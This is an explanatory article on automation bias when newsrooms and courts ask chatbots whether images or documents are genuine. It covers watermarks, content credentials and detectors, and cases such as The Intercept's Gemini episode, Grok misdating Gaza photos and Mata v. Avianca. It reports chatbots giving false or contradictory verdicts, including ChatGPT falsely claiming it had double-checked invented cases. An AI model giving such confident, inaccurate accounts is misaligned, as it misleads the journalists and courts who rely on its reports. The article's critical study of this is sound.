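# Automation bias when newsrooms and courts use chatbots to judge authenticity

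## What does it mean to treat a chatbot as a forensic authority?

Treating a chatbot as a forensic authority means accepting its answer as settling whether a photograph, video, document or piece of text is genuine and where it came from. Journalists, lawyers and judges sometimes put these questions to general chatbots, which are conversational AI models sold for everyday use, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Grok, and then act on the answers. Courts give this authority to trained examiners, usually after some inquiry into their methods, but people can give it to a chatbot just because it is available and answers fluently. Psychologists call the underlying weakness automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, and to discount evidence against it.

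Suppose an editor has ten minutes before a bulletin and an unverified photograph of cars afloat in an underpass. The reader who sent it, with the caption "Station Road, this morning", is not answering the phone. The editor uploads the picture to a chatbot and types "Is this real?" Within seconds, the chatbot produces a paragraph stating that the reflections look natural, that it found no AI watermark, and that the picture appears to be a genuine photograph, so the editor runs it.

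### Three questions in one

Suppose also that the chatbot was right. An agency photographer took the picture in 2019, in another country, and somebody has since cropped out the credit line. The editor has still published a falsehood, because "Is this real?" combines three questions. The first is authenticity, or whether an item is what it is claimed to be. This one is claimed to be a photograph from a camera, and it is. The second is provenance, or where the item came from, who made it and what has happened to it since, which here means the agency, the 2019 date and the crop. The third is whether the thing it is said to show is true, and it isn't, because Station Road is dry.

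Whether an item is authentic always depends on the claim made about it. An editor who asks whether this is an authentic photograph *of Station Road this morning* is asking all three questions at once, and inspecting the pixels will not answer the combined question.

A picture can also be fake when the event it depicts is real. In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread across Reddit and X. McConnell had gone into hospital on 14 June, which made the picture credible, but an AI model had generated it. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026), fact-checkers at Snopes confirmed that the picture was AI-generated by finding a hidden Google watermark in it.

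Companies that offer checking tools are fairly open about this limit. OpenAI warns that its verification tool does not confirm that content is accurate, unedited or presented in the correct context. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested seven chatbots on ten press photographs, asking separately whether each image was real and where and when the photographer took it. Columbia Journalism Review reported that such tools often answer these questions incorrectly.

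### Four sources of an answer

A chatbot's assessment of a picture can rest on the model's own inspection, a dedicated detector, a watermark or content credentials. These kinds of evidence differ greatly in the conclusions they can support.

**Own inspection.** Here the model judges an image by looking at it, and it may be looking at a reduced copy. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to image input for Claude, says that the software shrinks images above a size limit, then divides every image into blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. A frame of 3840 by 2160 pixels reaches the newer Claude models at 2576 by 1449, which is less than half the original pixels, and older models at about a seventh. Claude receives no metadata, so it gets neither the camera settings nor any signed record of origin. Anthropic tells customers that Claude cannot determine whether an image is AI-generated and that they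 should not rely on it to detect fakes.

Other companies' models may handle files differently, but a model that examines only the visible image can only look for errors in details such as hands, shadows and lettering. Generators now make few such mistakes, and Tech Newsday's *Google scales AI detection efforts with AI watermarking tech SynthID* (2026) describes visual inspection alone as no longer reliable. Inspection can still give an editor a lead on where a picture comes from. For example, if a model reads a shop sign in the background, the editor can check the location on a map.

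**Dedicated detectors** are programs built only to classify content as AI-made or not. They search for statistical traces that generators tend to leave. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector, for example, gives a score for each frame and a probability for the whole video. They don't need cooperation from whoever made the fake, which matters because people who want to deceive can choose a model that doesn't deliberately mark its output.

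A detector can label a genuine item fake (a false positive) or a fake item genuine (a false negative). In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) guessed that good proprietary detectors might reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cited research in which off-the-shelf image detectors fell below 70% precision on hard test sets, and attacks that in some cases reduced the share of deepfakes caught to below 30%. To interpret a detector's score, a reader therefore needs to know which detector and generator were involved and whether anyone had a motive to evade detection, and a chatbot's summary may leave all of this out.

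**Watermarks.** A watermark here is a hidden signal that a generating tool puts into its own output. In an image, the tool changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice, and a matching detector can read the signal later. Google DeepMind's SynthID marks the pixels of images and video and the frequencies of audio. Because the signal is part of the content, it can survive rescaling, recolouring and compression. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) cites a DeepMind test in which a version for partner companies caught 99.72% of marked images under the harshest alterations tried, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%.

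A detected SynthID mark is therefore strong evidence only that an AI tool that uses SynthID made *or edited* at least part of the file. Gizmodo's *Those Viral Photos of Elon and Zuck Are AI* went further and told readers that a photo with the mark is not real. That was true of the invented pictures of technology executives in the article, but it would not be true of a news photograph whose owner had used a Google AI tool to tidy the background. Watermarks can also be forged. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content look synthetic or synthetic content look authentic, and somebody who has worked out a watermarking method can add the mark to a real picture.

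A missing watermark does not prove that an item is genuine. The item may have come from a generator whose maker does not use the watermark, or from an older model, or it may have lost its watermark after it was made. EBU Spotlight (2026), a guide for broadcasters, reports that SynthID detection failed on a photograph of a screen showing a Google AI image. In eWeek's small test, OpenAI's checker recognised an original ChatGPT image but missed a screenshot of it.

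OpenAI's developer guide, *Content provenance*, correctly describes a "not detected" result as an absence of evidence, which users should not read as proof that a human made the item. Google is less careful in its Gemini help page, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. It tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID mark, Google AI did not create or edit the image. Further down the page, Google acknowledges that a mark may become undetectable after many alterations. An editor who reads only the first statement would wrongly take a missing mark as proof that Google AI was not involved.

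**Content credentials** are cryptographically signed metadata attached to a file. The technical standard comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program writes a record, called a manifest, of what device or tool produced the file, when, and with what changes, and then signs it. If somebody later tampers with the record, the signature will no longer match, and verification software can report the tampering.

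Some recent cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon can attach credentials, as can Google's Pixel 10 phone. So credentials are the only one of the four sources that can help show a photograph is real, while the others mostly look for signs of AI. Young and colleagues call a digital signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake.

Credentials are also the easiest of these signals to lose. A screenshot drops them, and some social media sites strip them on upload, so an editor can infer very little from their absence. A valid signature proves who made a statement about the file, not that the statement is true, and the Microsoft group stresses that readers can trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. The group also doubts that an ordinary offline camera can support a high-confidence result unless its hardware protects the signing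 process. An "invalid" message can have an innocent cause too, and Google lists software bugs and unsupported versions as examples.

The Microsoft researchers modelled 60 combinations of credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (short codes computed from a file and matched against a database). Only 20 gave high-confidence authentication, The Decoder reported, and each of those required either a valid manifest or a watermark that led back to one.

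All of this reaches the user through the same chat window. A chatbot can make a tool call, which is a request to separate software, and then report the result in its own words. When Google opened SynthID checks to Gemini users in November 2025, it announced that Gemini would look for the watermark and also use "its own reasoning" to compose a reply. The same reply can therefore include claims based on a watermark decoder and claims based on how the shadows look, all stated with equal confidence. The chatbot can also fail to relay the tool's result correctly, and reporters have received contradictory SynthID answers from a chatbot.

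### Which checker reads whose marks

For some years SynthID covered only Google's own output. On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its developer interface would carry SynthID. The company had been attaching content credentials to images since 2024. It extended SynthID to supported audio on 31 July. OpenAI images made before the May change have no SynthID mark.

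Companies that shared a watermark technology did not at first share a detector. Gemini detects SynthID watermarks only from Google's tools, so it missed a ChatGPT image in eWeek's July test. A picture may therefore have a SynthID watermark even if a Gemini check finds none. Google narrowed this gap in October 2026 by opening a separate checker to the public at synthid.com, as announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026). The checker reads marks from four companies, and Apple is due to be added, according to *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026).

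| Checker | What it can recognise | Media |
|---|---|---|
| synthid.com | SynthID marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao | Images, video, audio |
| Gemini app | SynthID marks from Google only; content credentials from supported products of many companies | Images, video, audio |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's own SynthID marks and credentials | Images, audio, PDFs |
| Meta's scanner | Meta's own watermark, Content Seal | Images, video, audio |
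| TikTok's detector | Marks and credentials from ByteDance tools | Images, video |
| Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector | Statistical traces of AI generation, with no watermark needed | Video |

Even the watermark checker with the broadest coverage does not cover much AI-generated content. Google states on synthid.com that the tool "is not a general AI detector", Rijo reports. Many open-source models add no watermark. The voice-cloning company ElevenLabs appeared among Google's SynthID partners in May, but not among the four companies the site listed in October.

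Verification tools cover written material the least. OpenAI lets only approved organisations check text, and although its public page accepts PDFs, it checks them only for traces of OpenAI's own tools. Young and colleagues point out that paraphrasing can defeat any text watermark and that short passages are hard to test. A lawyer who asks a chatbot whether a disputed letter is genuine will therefore usually get only the model's own reading of it.

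### Automation bias and deserved trust

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, which psychologists have studied in experiments since the 1990s. A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice. For example, a freelancer sends in a genuine photograph of a police officer striking a protester, and a chatbot labels it AI-made because one hand looks odd. The editor drops the picture, even though the freelancer has offered the original file and the frames taken just before and after.

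An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the flooded underpass example, the chatbot raised no doubt about the caption, so the editor did not run the reverse image search that could have turned up the 2019 original. Every statement in the chatbot's reply may still have been correct. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, links both errors to imperfect decision aids, and every source of an answer described above is imperfect.

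Over-reliance is a related but broader term for the habit of accepting a system's output more often than its accuracy warrants. If a chatbot is wrong about three pictures in ten and an editor with time to check follows it on all ten, that is over-reliance, even for the seven it gets right. An editor who follows a tool that is right 99 times in 100 and is misled by the one error may just have been unlucky.

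Believing a machine is not in itself a sign of bias. The Snopes fact-checkers were right to trust a SynthID detection, because they wanted to know whether AI was involved in making the picture, and a positive result is good evidence that it was. If the check had found nothing and they had then declared the photograph real, they would have been trusting the same tool on a question it cannot answer. Trust is deserved when it depends on how reliable the tool is for the particular question and yields to good evidence against the result. Automation bias is trust that adjusts too little, or not at all, to the tool's reliability and to contrary evidence.

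This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, partly because people come to trust tools that work well. Young and colleagues describe a paradox of detectors: the better they perform, the more confidence people place in them, and the more damage the remaining failures do. With a chatbot, that confidence can also extend from one task to another. An editor who has seen it report a real watermark correctly has some reason to trust it about the next watermark, but no reason to trust its opinion of the shadows in an image.

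## How have newsrooms relied on chatbots to judge images and video?

The fullest record of a newsroom relying on a chatbot to judge a picture is The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide*, its reporters' own account of checking an image that the White House posted on X on 22 January 2026. The image showed Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights activist in Minnesota, weeping as officers led her away under arrest. The reporters asked Gemini whether the image carried Google's SynthID watermark and published its answer, which was yes. They then got two more answers that contradicted the first.

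### The Intercept and the White House picture

The reporters had good reason to doubt the picture before they used a chatbot. About half an hour before the White House post, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted a photograph of the same scene in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. Image searches found no copy of the weeping version older than the White House's. Jordan Kushner, an attorney for Levy Armstrong who was at the arrest, said she was calm and "definitely wasn't crying". The White House did not deny altering the picture, and pointed to a spokesman's post on X that ended "The memes will continue". The Intercept reported all of this in its original story, *White House Doctored Photo With AI*.

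The reporters asked Gemini the narrower question of whether somebody had used Google's AI to make the change, as Google advised on its SynthID page. The reporters uploaded three files: the picture as saved from X, a copy they had cropped and re-encoded to see whether a watermark would survive, and Noem's photograph for comparison. Gemini replied that, based on SynthID's results, Google AI had probably generated or modified all or part of the first two files, and that Noem's version was apparently the original. The newsroom then reported that the White House had posted a picture doctored with Google's AI.

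A few hours after publication, Google told the reporters that it had no official comment to add. Minutes later a spokesperson wrote that the company could not reproduce the result, asked for the exact files, and then asked whether the reporters could get the same answer again. When they tried, Gemini did not mention SynthID, although their question had named the tool, and called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It also described Levy Armstrong as looking stoic, which fits Noem's version and not the one they had asked about. On a third attempt less than an hour later, Gemini did mention SynthID and answered that the image was not made with Google AI, though the tool could not rule out other companies' products.

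The first and third replies both cite a watermark check, but they cannot both be right about the same file. The second seems to come from the model's own poor inspection of the picture. In the first, Gemini wrote that markers in the files pointed to the use of Google's tools "to alter the subject's appearance", but a SynthID watermark does not describe an edit. The claim about appearance presumably came from the model comparing the pictures, or from the wording of the question.

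Nobody knows which answer was correct. The first may have been a false positive or the third a false negative, and the reporters had no easy way to read the watermark except through Gemini. Gemini may also have failed to run the detector the first time, or misreported its result. Six months later, Gemini did have a fault of this general kind. *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results* (Schenk, 2026) showed that it was repeating the first file's result for later files in the same chat, but nobody has linked that fault to the January case.

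Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, repeatedly asked the reporters for the exact wording of their first question to Gemini. They had screenshots of Gemini's answers but had not kept the prompt, and could only describe it as a straightforward request to check for SynthID. Without the exact wording, neither side could test whether the phrasing had steered Gemini towards a yes. The newsroom isn't solely to blame, because it gave Google the files and details of the query so that the company could search its own logs. Jabbari eventually replied, "Sorry, don't have anything for you." Running the file through the public checker that Google opened in October 2026 might show which answer was right about the watermark, but not what happened inside Gemini in January.

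On 24 January, two days after the contradictory replies, The Intercept amended the article and its headline. The amended story makes three claims. The first is that somebody doctored the picture, which Noem's photograph and Kushner's account support without any software. The second, still in the headline, is that the doctoring was done with AI. The photograph and Kushner's account cannot show this, but it has some outside support. Poynter (2026), a journalism institute, notes that several other outlets debunked the picture and that some of them cited AI detection tools. The third claim, that Google's AI was used, rested on Gemini alone, and it was the one the newsroom had to qualify. The line under the headline still says that an Intercept analysis "indicated" the use of Google's tools.

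The reporters took some care by ordinary standards. They followed Google's instructions, included a comparison picture and tested a degraded copy. But they submitted all three files in one exchange, so these precautions could not show how much Gemini's answer might vary between attempts, and they repeated the question only when Google asked them to. Their account describes the first reply as "confirmation from Google", which treats a chatbot's output as a statement by the company. The reporters based a specific public accusation on that single reply, although this can't strictly be called a commission error because Gemini's first answer may have been right.

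### The bridge in Lancaster

The BBC used a chatbot in December 2025 with less risk, because one of its reporters could check the scene in person. After a small earthquake shook Lancashire on 3 December, a picture spread on social media that seemed to show major damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and stopped all trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it. It fully reopened the line at about 02:00. The disruption delayed 32 trains (Abo Marq, 2025, *U.K. Rail Disruptions After AI-Generated Image of Bridge Collapse Circulates*).

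A BBC reporter visited the bridge and found it undamaged. The BBC also ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which picked out areas that might have been manipulated. The BBC then published a story calling the image fake, and the story needed no correction.

The chatbot added very little to this. If it had found nothing odd, the picture would still have been false, because the bridge was standing. Even a correct finding of AI editing would not have settled whether the bridge was damaged, since an edited photograph can still show real damage. The marked areas may have shown readers what to look for, and they might have been a useful early hint if nobody could have reached the bridge that night.

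People can supply hints of this sort too. Naomi Owusu, who runs the live-publishing company Tickaroo, pointed to unnaturally intense lighting and fallen stones that looked "oddly fresh". She also noticed that a metal fence was missing and that a nearby house seemed to be in the wrong position, which was more useful because anyone who knew the place could check. Owusu added that no single detail proved the picture fake. Two weeks after the scare, the law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) still described the image's origin as unverified and AI generation as only suspected, so the chatbot had not settled how the picture was made either.

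Later accounts gave the chatbot a bigger part. Abo Marq mentions the reporter's visit but credits the chatbot check with refuting the image. Railway News' *Network Rail* puts the chatbot analysis under the heading of verification, next to the engineers' inspection, as an early indication that the picture was not authentic. A reader could easily conclude that Network Rail had used a chatbot to decide about the trains. Neither account names the chatbot or gives the question the BBC asked it. The BBC had much better evidence than the chatbot's answer, but the retellings still gave the chatbot some forensic authority.

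### Verdicts turned against newsrooms

In the summer of 2025, the people putting these questions to chatbots were mostly readers. "Hey @Grok, is this true?" had become a common response to viral posts on X, according to DW's *Grok gets it wrong on Gaza's malnourished kids* (2025). Grok is X's built-in chatbot, so users can get an answer without leaving the conversation, and everyone else there can read it.

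That July the French newspaper Libération published a photograph of a starving child in Gaza that Omar Al-Qattaa of the news agency AFP had taken that month. Grok wrongly placed the photograph in Yemen in 2016, and internet users accused Libération of manipulation, according to *Grok, is that Gaza?* (2025), an AFP report published by Arab News. Journalists at the Belgian broadcaster VRT identified what appears to be the same picture with a simple Google search. It shows a two-year-old boy named Yazan, whom Al-Qattaa photographed on 23 July in the Al-Shati refugee camp.

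It was Libération's accusers, not the newspaper, who relied on a chatbot, and they favoured its answer over a named photographer, a date and a place. But Eurovision News Spotlight's *The Gaza hunger crisis*, which reports VRT's findings, attributes the doubts about such pictures to a campaign by pro-Israel accounts. The case is therefore not a clear example of automation bias, since some of the people who quoted Grok may have trusted it too much, and others may just have welcomed an answer that suited them.

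Within days, Grok misidentified a second Al-Qattaa photograph. It showed nine-year-old Mariam Dawwas in Gaza City on 2 August, but Grok said it showed Amal Hussain, a Yemeni girl, in 2018. Critics then accused Aymeric Caron, a French MP who had posted the picture, of spreading disinformation. Grok eventually acknowledged the error when users challenged it, but repeated it the next day. AFP also tested Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral that is trained partly on AFP's articles. It too placed the photograph in Yemen, so anyone who had checked one chatbot against the other would have found that they agreed.

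The same thing happened to other publishers' pictures:

- An Associated Press photograph of a girl pleading for food in Gaza ran on front pages around the world. Grok placed it in Iraq in 2014, as Dirga (2025), in *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo*, reported for the Australian agency AAP.
- Grok dated another set of Associated Press photographs from Gaza to Yemen in 2016. Atkinson (2025), in *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake*, traced them to the photographer Jehad Alshrafi and to July 2025.
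- Grok and ChatGPT both attributed photographs from the San Francisco Chronicle to the evacuation of Afghanistan. The fact-checkers at PolitiFact established that the newspaper's pictures were real, according to Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, and Grok corrected itself only after hours of argument on X.
- Grok dated protest footage on the US channel MSNBC to 2017. That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”* showed that no copy existed online before October 2025 and that the trees carried different foliage from those in footage of the 2017 march.

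In most of these cases somebody could correct the chatbot quickly because a news organisation had kept a record of who took the picture, where and when. An image without such a record takes more work to verify. In March 2026 people asked chatbots about an aerial photograph of graves dug for schoolgirls killed in the bombing of Minab, in Iran. Gemini placed it in Turkey after the 2023 earthquake and Grok placed it in Jakarta during the Covid pandemic, and each cited sources that did not confirm its answer. Researchers confirmed the location by matching the photograph to satellite images, then to dozens of other pictures and to video of the same site, according to a news article reposted by SztupY (2026).

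A chatbot can also wrongly attribute a fake image to a newsroom. After a knife attack on a train near Huntingdon, in England, an AI-generated picture of an injured man in a carriage circulated online. Google Lens, a picture-search tool, described it in an AI-written summary as a still from a BBC news report and linked to a BBC article about the attack. Grok called it apparently genuine. Full Fact's *Grok and Google Lens AI overviews claim fake imagery shows Huntingdon train* (2025) found no evidence for the BBC attribution. The BBC had done nothing wrong and had no obvious way of knowing that a search tool was attributing the picture to it.

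### Maduro and McConnell

Newsrooms have also declined to rely on AI tools, or used them well. On 3 January 2026 US forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and within hours two photographs that seemed to show him in custody were spreading online. The New York Times had to decide whether to print them and found AI detection tools of little help, according to Poynter, whose report does not mention a chatbot.

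Editors at the Times used knowledge of the objects shown in two pictures of Nicolás Maduro to judge them, and published neither. One showed an aircraft cabin with two rows of windows, which matched no aircraft that the newspaper's analysts could identify. Maduro's clothes also differed between the two pictures. Meaghan Looram, the newspaper's director of photography, described the process in a column that CounterPunch's *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima* (2026) discusses.

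A third photograph came from President Trump's own social media account. It was cropped and of poor quality, and may have been a picture of a printout or a screen. The Times could not verify this one before going to print either, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Maduro Photos Show the Challenge of Determining Whether Evidence is AI Generated* (2026). Its editors published it anyway, reasoning that the president's decision to post it was news even if the picture was fake. This meant they only had to establish that Trump had posted the picture, not that it showed Maduro aboard a warship. According to CounterPunch, the photograph was by all accounts authentic.

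Software did better on some of the other Maduro pictures. CBS News ran a widely shared image through SynthID and found that Google AI had probably generated or edited it. CBS also found that a video generated from the image was posted about twelve hours before Maduro actually left his plane in New York. The timing alone is strong evidence that the image was fake. But two detectors gave CBS inconsistent results on another picture, which showed Maduro in an aircraft with soldiers.

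The fact-checking charity Full Fact also examined a copy of a Maduro image that had lost its watermark, perhaps through heavy editing. Full Fact judged the copy to be AI-generated because it closely resembled a version known to be fake and a forensic scientist, Siwei Lyu, found odd reflections and textures in it. An X account had also claimed to have made the image with AI, and real footage of Maduro's arrival looked quite different.

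Some Taiwanese newsrooms published a fake image of Maduro without catching it. Annie Lab (2026), a fact-checking project, found a SynthID watermark in the image, which was still readable in the reprocessed copy on Yahoo News Taiwan. The same media had quoted unnamed sources about Maduro's distress in prison. Annie Lab could not establish whether those claims were true, and the watermark could not help verify them.

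The fake hospital picture of Senator Mitch McConnell is the clearest success. Snopes detected its watermark on 8 July 2026, and Lead Stories, another fact-checking site, checked the picture separately. In *FAKE Photo Of Mitch McConnell On Life Support Was Generated Using OpenAI*, Payne (2026) ran it through OpenAI's verification page, a standalone tool rather than a chatbot, which found a SynthID mark from OpenAI's products. Payne also listed visual flaws, such as tubes that connected to nothing, and searched two news services for credible reports that McConnell was on life support but found none.

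News coverage presented this as a win for Google's watermark, and The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* says the mark survived screenshots across Reddit and X. The claim that this was the first such case is doubtful, given what CBS had found in January. The success also depended a good deal on timing and the choice of tool. The same fake made in April, before OpenAI adopted SynthID, would not have carried the mark. An editor who followed the usual advice to ask Gemini would probably have received a negative answer, because Gemini could not read OpenAI's marks.

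The dispute continued after the fake was exposed. On 12 July McConnell's office released a real photograph of him with a newspaper, and a supposed close-up of it spread online. The print in the close-up was sharp but garbled, as AI-made lettering often is. Thompson (2026), in *FAKE Garbled Newspaper Text Does NOT Appear*, found that an AI tool had generated the close-up. The newsprint in the real photograph is out of focus, so zooming in just enlarges the blur, but the layout matches that day's Washington Post sports section. Some people also wondered why the picture on McConnell's website was a different shape. A forensic expert told PolitiFact that it appeared to be a simple crop of the larger image.

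### What the incident trackers record

The Intercept case appears to be the only well-documented one in which a newsroom published a chatbot's verdict on a picture and then had to amend its story. It is not in the main list of AI mistakes in journalism, which Tobitt (2026) keeps for the trade publication Press Gazette. *AI in journalism* had more than thirty entries by October 2026, going back to January 2023. Most concern invented authors, fabricated quotations or AI-written text. Two are mainly about news pictures. In one, The Sun, The Telegraph and several other papers ran an AI-manipulated image of Thai police officers in drag. In the other, a Norwegian local paper used AI to correct the colours in a photograph and altered two politicians' faces. No entry records a chatbot's wrong answer about authenticity. Tobitt describes the list as a selection of the main examples and asks readers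 to report omissions.

The OECD's broader monitor of AI incidents does mention a newsroom's use of a chatbot, but as a benefit. *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* treats the Lancaster hoax as an incident because of the software suspected of making the picture. The monitor lists the BBC's article separately, as background information, with an AI-written note that the chatbot "helped detect the manipulation". Because the monitor sorts events by the harm that an AI system caused, a chatbot check that only accompanied better evidence counts as a success, whether or not the check was reliable.

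Tobitt's list includes several cases of journalists trusting a chatbot's text without checking it, so its lack of entries about pictures does not mean that journalists generally distrust chatbots. In May 2026 The New York Times corrected a story in which a reporter had presented an AI tool's summary of a Canadian politician's views as a direct quotation. Its editors wrote that the reporter should have checked what the tool returned. Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper editor, published quotations from chatbot summaries on a blog about journalism, and a reporter later found unverifiable quotations in 15 of its 53 posts. A false quotation is easier to expose than a false verdict on a picture, because the person quoted can object.

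Fact-checkers often question chatbots to test them. Space Daily reports that AFP's fact-checkers in Uruguay asked Gemini about an AI-generated image of a woman, and that it classified the image as authentic and produced made-up details about who she was. Full Fact tested several models on its own pending stories and logged 39 major errors in five months. Neither organisation published the answers as findings, so these are not cases of reliance. But the errors make it likely that a newsroom that regularly asks chatbots such questions and believes the answers will eventually publish a wrong one.

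No one can work out how often this happens from the incidents on record. Nobody counts how often journalists ask a chatbot about a picture, and published stories rarely mention it when the answer was correct. Some wrong answers never reach print because somebody notices a contradiction, as Schenk did when Gemini gave different results for the same video during a fact-check. The Intercept's case became public because the newsroom had named Google, Google disputed the result, and the reporters chose to publish the replies that undermined their story.

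Omission errors are even harder to see. When several British outlets ran pictures of an earthquake in Afghanistan that were probably AI-made, Full Fact's *‘Afghanistan earthquake’ images used by major UK media outlets* reported that Google Lens had flagged them and that an expert agreed. Corrections seldom include details such as whether anyone at those outlets had first asked a chatbot and received a reassuring answer. If an editor rejects a genuine photograph because a chatbot labelled it fake, there is no published error to correct.

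## How have courts and lawyers relied on chatbots and AI detectors?

No court, prosecutor or police force appears to have publicly acknowledged asking a general chatbot whether an exhibit was genuine. Two cases come fairly close. Colombia's Supreme Court used a dedicated detector to judge whether AI had written a legal brief, and a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether court decisions it had invented were real. Experts and judges elsewhere have asked chatbots about investment returns, tool handles and a dog in a hot car, but those cases are only analogous because nobody was asking whether an item was genuine. Still, courts have to give reasons and can make lawyers explain themselves under oath, so all these cases often show what people asked and what they did with the answer.

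### A detector's score in Colombia

In early 2026, the criminal chamber of Colombia's Supreme Court dismissed an appeal in order AP760-2026. The chamber had run the lawyer's brief through Winston AI, a commercial detector of AI-written text, which scored it 7% human.

Of all the cases, this one comes closest to a forensic verdict, because judges used software to decide where a document came from and cited the result in a ruling. However, the software, Winston AI, is not a chatbot, and the document was a brief, not evidence. A brief's origin also doesn't determine whether its argument is sound, since lawyers can write hopeless appeals without help and a careful lawyer can use AI to produce a good one.

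The score also can't be read as a 7% chance that a person wrote the brief. To work out that chance, the judges would have needed to know how often Winston AI gives such low scores to legal Spanish written by people, and roughly what share of the briefs they receive comes from AI.

Lawyers responded by running the ruling through detectors, along with legal texts written before chatbots existed. The older texts are a better test because a detector that labels a text from the 1990s AI-written is wrong, whereas judges may have used AI to draft a 2026 ruling.

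The same chamber was more cautious on 20 March 2026, when it rejected an appeal by a man sentenced to 16 years for sexually abusing his son. His lawyer had stated that he wrote the brief with the help of AI, so the judges did not need a detector. Writing for the chamber in *AP1902-2026*, Barbosa Castillo (2026) cited the earlier order as a similar case in which technology had helped to reveal the use of AI. He set aside the question of how reliable detectors are, but acknowledged that they may react to passages copied from earlier rulings, to particular words and even to very good writing. A footnote adds that judges' own decisions, especially standardised ones, have long had these features, which is a good reason to expect false positives on court documents.

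The chamber based its decision on defects that anyone could check by reading the brief, and that would have defeated the appeal whether a person or a chatbot had written it. The lawyer had set out five grounds of appeal in the same template without naming the defendant, the victim or any witness. One ground alleged a "false judgement of certainty", which Colombian law does not recognise as an error of fact. That ground also complained of contradictions in the boy's testimony but did not identify any.

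Barbosa Castillo also listed signs that a brief is AI-written, some much stronger than others. A leftover prompt is close to proof. Invented case law is a strong sign and easy to check. Flat, generic language is weak evidence, because lawyers can produce it without AI. In the same order, Barbosa Castillo complains that they file templates from other cases and long extracts from old judgments.

In February 2026, the court's civil chamber dealt with a suspect brief without needing to know how the lawyer had written it. The lawyer had described his case law as verifiable in the court's own reporting office, as quoted in the Corte Suprema de Justicia's *AC739-2026* (2026). The chamber asked him to explain the citations before it ruled. According to El Cronista's *La Corte Suprema toma decisión histórica*, it confirmed that he had cited rulings whose numbers, dates and judges appeared in no official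 register. It fined him 15 times the monthly minimum wage. This procedure was much sounder than relying on a detector's score, because a register can show whether a ruling exists and the lawyer had a chance to produce it.

Colombia already had rules on judges' own use of AI. In December 2024 the Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the courts, adopted guidelines numbered PCSJA24-12243. Barbosa Castillo describes Article 8(3) as restricting judges and court staff from using AI tools to weigh evidence, examine facts, make value judgements or resolve legal problems.

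It is debatable whether this restriction covers running a brief through a detector. Who wrote a document is a question of fact, Winston AI is itself an AI tool, and its result counted against one of the parties. Applying the restriction seems to fit at least the rule's purpose of keeping such judgements with people. The chamber could reply that a brief is not evidence and that the score only supported its own reading. Ceballos (2026), in *Corte Constitucional fija límites al uso de la IA en la justicia*, reported in July that Colombia's Constitutional Court and judicial disciplinary commission had set limits on the use of AI in the justice system.

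### Asking ChatGPT about its own inventions

The best-known case of a lawyer misled by a chatbot, *Mata v. Avianca*, includes a direct question about authenticity. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for decisions showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline, using prompts such as "show me more cases". ChatGPT made up decisions, and on 1 March 2023 Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca filed a document that cited them.

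At some point Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, was real, what its source was, and whether the other cases were fake. Judge Kevin Castel attached screenshots of the exchange to his ruling, *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). According to the ruling, ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that Schwartz could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two commercial legal databases, and in the published law reports. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, reproduces the wording. When asked for its source, ChatGPT apologised for earlier confusion, said it had double-checked, and repeated that the case "does indeed exist", but it gave no link or document that Schwartz could have opened.

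Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked these questions. In an affidavit of 25 May he wrote that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggested that he had asked before at least one of the filings and had believed the answer. In a declaration of 6 June he wrote that he asked only after 4 May, when the court ordered LoDuca to explain why it should not sanction him. In this account, Schwartz already "highly suspected" that *Varghese* was not real, and his doubts about ChatGPT were confirmed when it still responded that the case was real. Castel called the explanations shifting and contradictory, and treated them as evidence of bad faith.

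If the first account is true, Schwartz made a commission error. If the second is true, the answer misled nobody, because the invented cases were already before the court and Schwartz no longer trusted ChatGPT. The screenshots have no dates, so they don't show which account is true.

Schwartz's testimony about the earlier weeks sounds more like automation bias. He had assumed that ChatGPT was "like a super search engine". His failure to find the full text of *Varghese* was good evidence against ChatGPT's output, but he explained it away by supposing that the decision might be unpublished, under appeal or hard to access.

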